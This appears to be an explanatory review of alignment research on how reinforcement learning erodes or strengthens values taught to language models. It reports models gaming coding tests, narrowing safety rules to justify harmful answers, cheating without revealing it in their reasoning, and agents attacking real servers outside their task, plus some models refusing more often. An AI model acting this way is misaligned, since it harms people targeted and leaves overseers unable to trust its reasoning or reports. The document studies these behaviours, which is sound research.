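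The bad reward may not fully explain that loss, because the preference for American companies also fell without it. Khursheed and colleagues gave two of the taught models ordinary coding RL, in which the models fixed bugs and could not pass by editing the tests. The preference fell from nearly 100 percent to 59.5 percent in one model and 77.0 percent in the other. In another control, the researchers removed the rewarded harmful requests from the first experiment. The cheese preference stayed at 90 percent or more, but the preference for America ended between 19 and 89 percent.

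Ordinary coding RL also seems to have increased lying, from 18.6 to 25.2 percent in one model and from 18.2 to 22.7 percent in the other. Training that rewarded cheating on the exploitable coding tasks had raised the rates to 29.4 and 20.0 percent, so its effect on lying was not clearly worse than that of ordinary coding RL. But harmful actions in the workplace test did not increase after ordinary coding RL, and the models cheated less than before on one set of coding tasks.

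These controls are some of the most direct evidence that training for skill can weaken a taught value that has nothing to do with the task. But each used only one training run per model, and a loyalty researchers have just added to a small model may be easier to lose than honesty in a large one. Nobody knows why the preference for cheeses lasted better. This may be because the constitution gave exact lists of cheeses, while favouring America required the model to recognize companies and apply a general idea to them.

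The experiments that rewarded misconduct were also deliberately extreme. Half of the requests in the first used the special style, and every coding task in the second was exploitable. An occasional mistake in a developer's tests would put much less pressure on a model's values.

### Models' excuses and salespeople's excuses

The taught models' reasoning narrowed the rule against harm until the request fell outside it, and seldom rejected the rule itself. In one case the model reasoned that the request involved a crime but not violence. In another, which gave the study its title, it called a weapon small. This resembles an excuse found in research on mis-selling, that gaming the rules is "not strictly illegal". Khursheed and colleagues also cite real incidents. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face although they had noted in their reasoning that this was outside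 their task, and a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated.

A salesperson's excuse for breaking a rule is some evidence that they still hold the value behind it, but a model's excuse is much weaker evidence. The constitution training had taught these models to consider their rules before answering. RL then strengthened whatever reasoning led to a rewarded answer. In a model that starts by checking its rules, that reasoning will usually conclude that the rules permit the answer. The excuse could therefore be a leftover habit of mentioning rules.

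This can't be the whole explanation. Among the taught models' seriously harmful answers, 86 percent followed reasoning that included a judgement that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer it, against 24 percent for the original model. But among those answers, the taught models narrowed the rule 72 percent of the time, against 25 percent for the original model. Learning the constitution seems to have made the models more likely both to mention a rule and to argue their way around one.

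The models' excuses resemble a salesperson's in wording but not in function. A salesperson's excuse can relieve guilt or satisfy a suspicious colleague. Nobody measured anything like guilt in these models, and the judges that set their reward saw only the final answers, so the excuses could not have influenced them. A salesperson who misleads customers but is honest at home has kept a value outside the job. The models seemed to do the same when they refused harmful requests in ordinary wording, but the training had rewarded those refusals. The lower rates of lying and of cheating on written tasks are better evidence that some of the models' values survived, because the reward did not cover those behaviours.

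Developers can read a model's excuses, so a monitor could check during training for reasoning that argues a rule away, and flag it. It would not catch everything. Khursheed and colleagues describe work by Colognese and Ward, who taught models to oppose cheating and then rewarded them for cheating. The models that learned to cheat made more excuses, but they also more often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

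### Adding good conduct to the training

If RL can spread bad conduct beyond a task, it may also spread good conduct. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by replacing 5 percent of an OpenAI model's ordinary RL with training that rewarded 15 beneficial traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, in conversations. The conversations covered 12 fields, including medicine, law and business, and many involved conflicting interests or uncertain facts. A comparison model received the same amount of training, but only ordinary RL.

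The model with the added conversations did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and benefit, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. Its skills did not decline. On a software engineering test, for example, it scored 30.5 percent, against 23.4 percent for the comparison model.

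The improvement also extended to other subjects. When the added conversations were only about health, the model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, most of them outside health. It scored 40 percent for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, against 14 percent for the comparison model. Khursheed and colleagues had found no such benefit in coding when they mixed questions about the constitution into training, even though these made up about a quarter of it. But all of their coding tasks rewarded cheating, and a small amount of good conduct elsewhere may not be enough to offset that.

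A further control showed that the reward mattered, not just the subject of the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly. This agrees with the main finding about Argentine conscripts and students taught by economists, who changed in ways that resembled what their training favoured.

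Some of the gain came from refusing more often. The model refused 23.9 percent of the time on the safety evaluations, against 13.2 percent for the comparison model, and 2.7 percent of the time in everyday conversation, against 1.5 percent. But refusals don't explain the whole gain, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

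The new traits were also harder to override with a prompt. An instruction to give bad medical guidance lowered average scores on health and mental health evaluations from 0.40 to 0.14 in the comparison model and from 0.46 to 0.34 in the model with the added conversations. Both models responded about equally well to an instruction to be careful and helpful, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

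Evidence that the traits also resist further training is weaker. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give harmful medical advice and then tested them on other subjects. On three broad evaluations, scores fell by an average of 36 points in the comparison model and 10 points in the model with beneficial traits. The comparison model in this test had not yet been through RL, although Khursheed and colleagues describe it as having had equal training. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, the difference could therefore come from the beneficial traits or from extensive RL of any kind. Giving the same harmful fine-tuning to the model with only ordinary RL would separate the two explanations.
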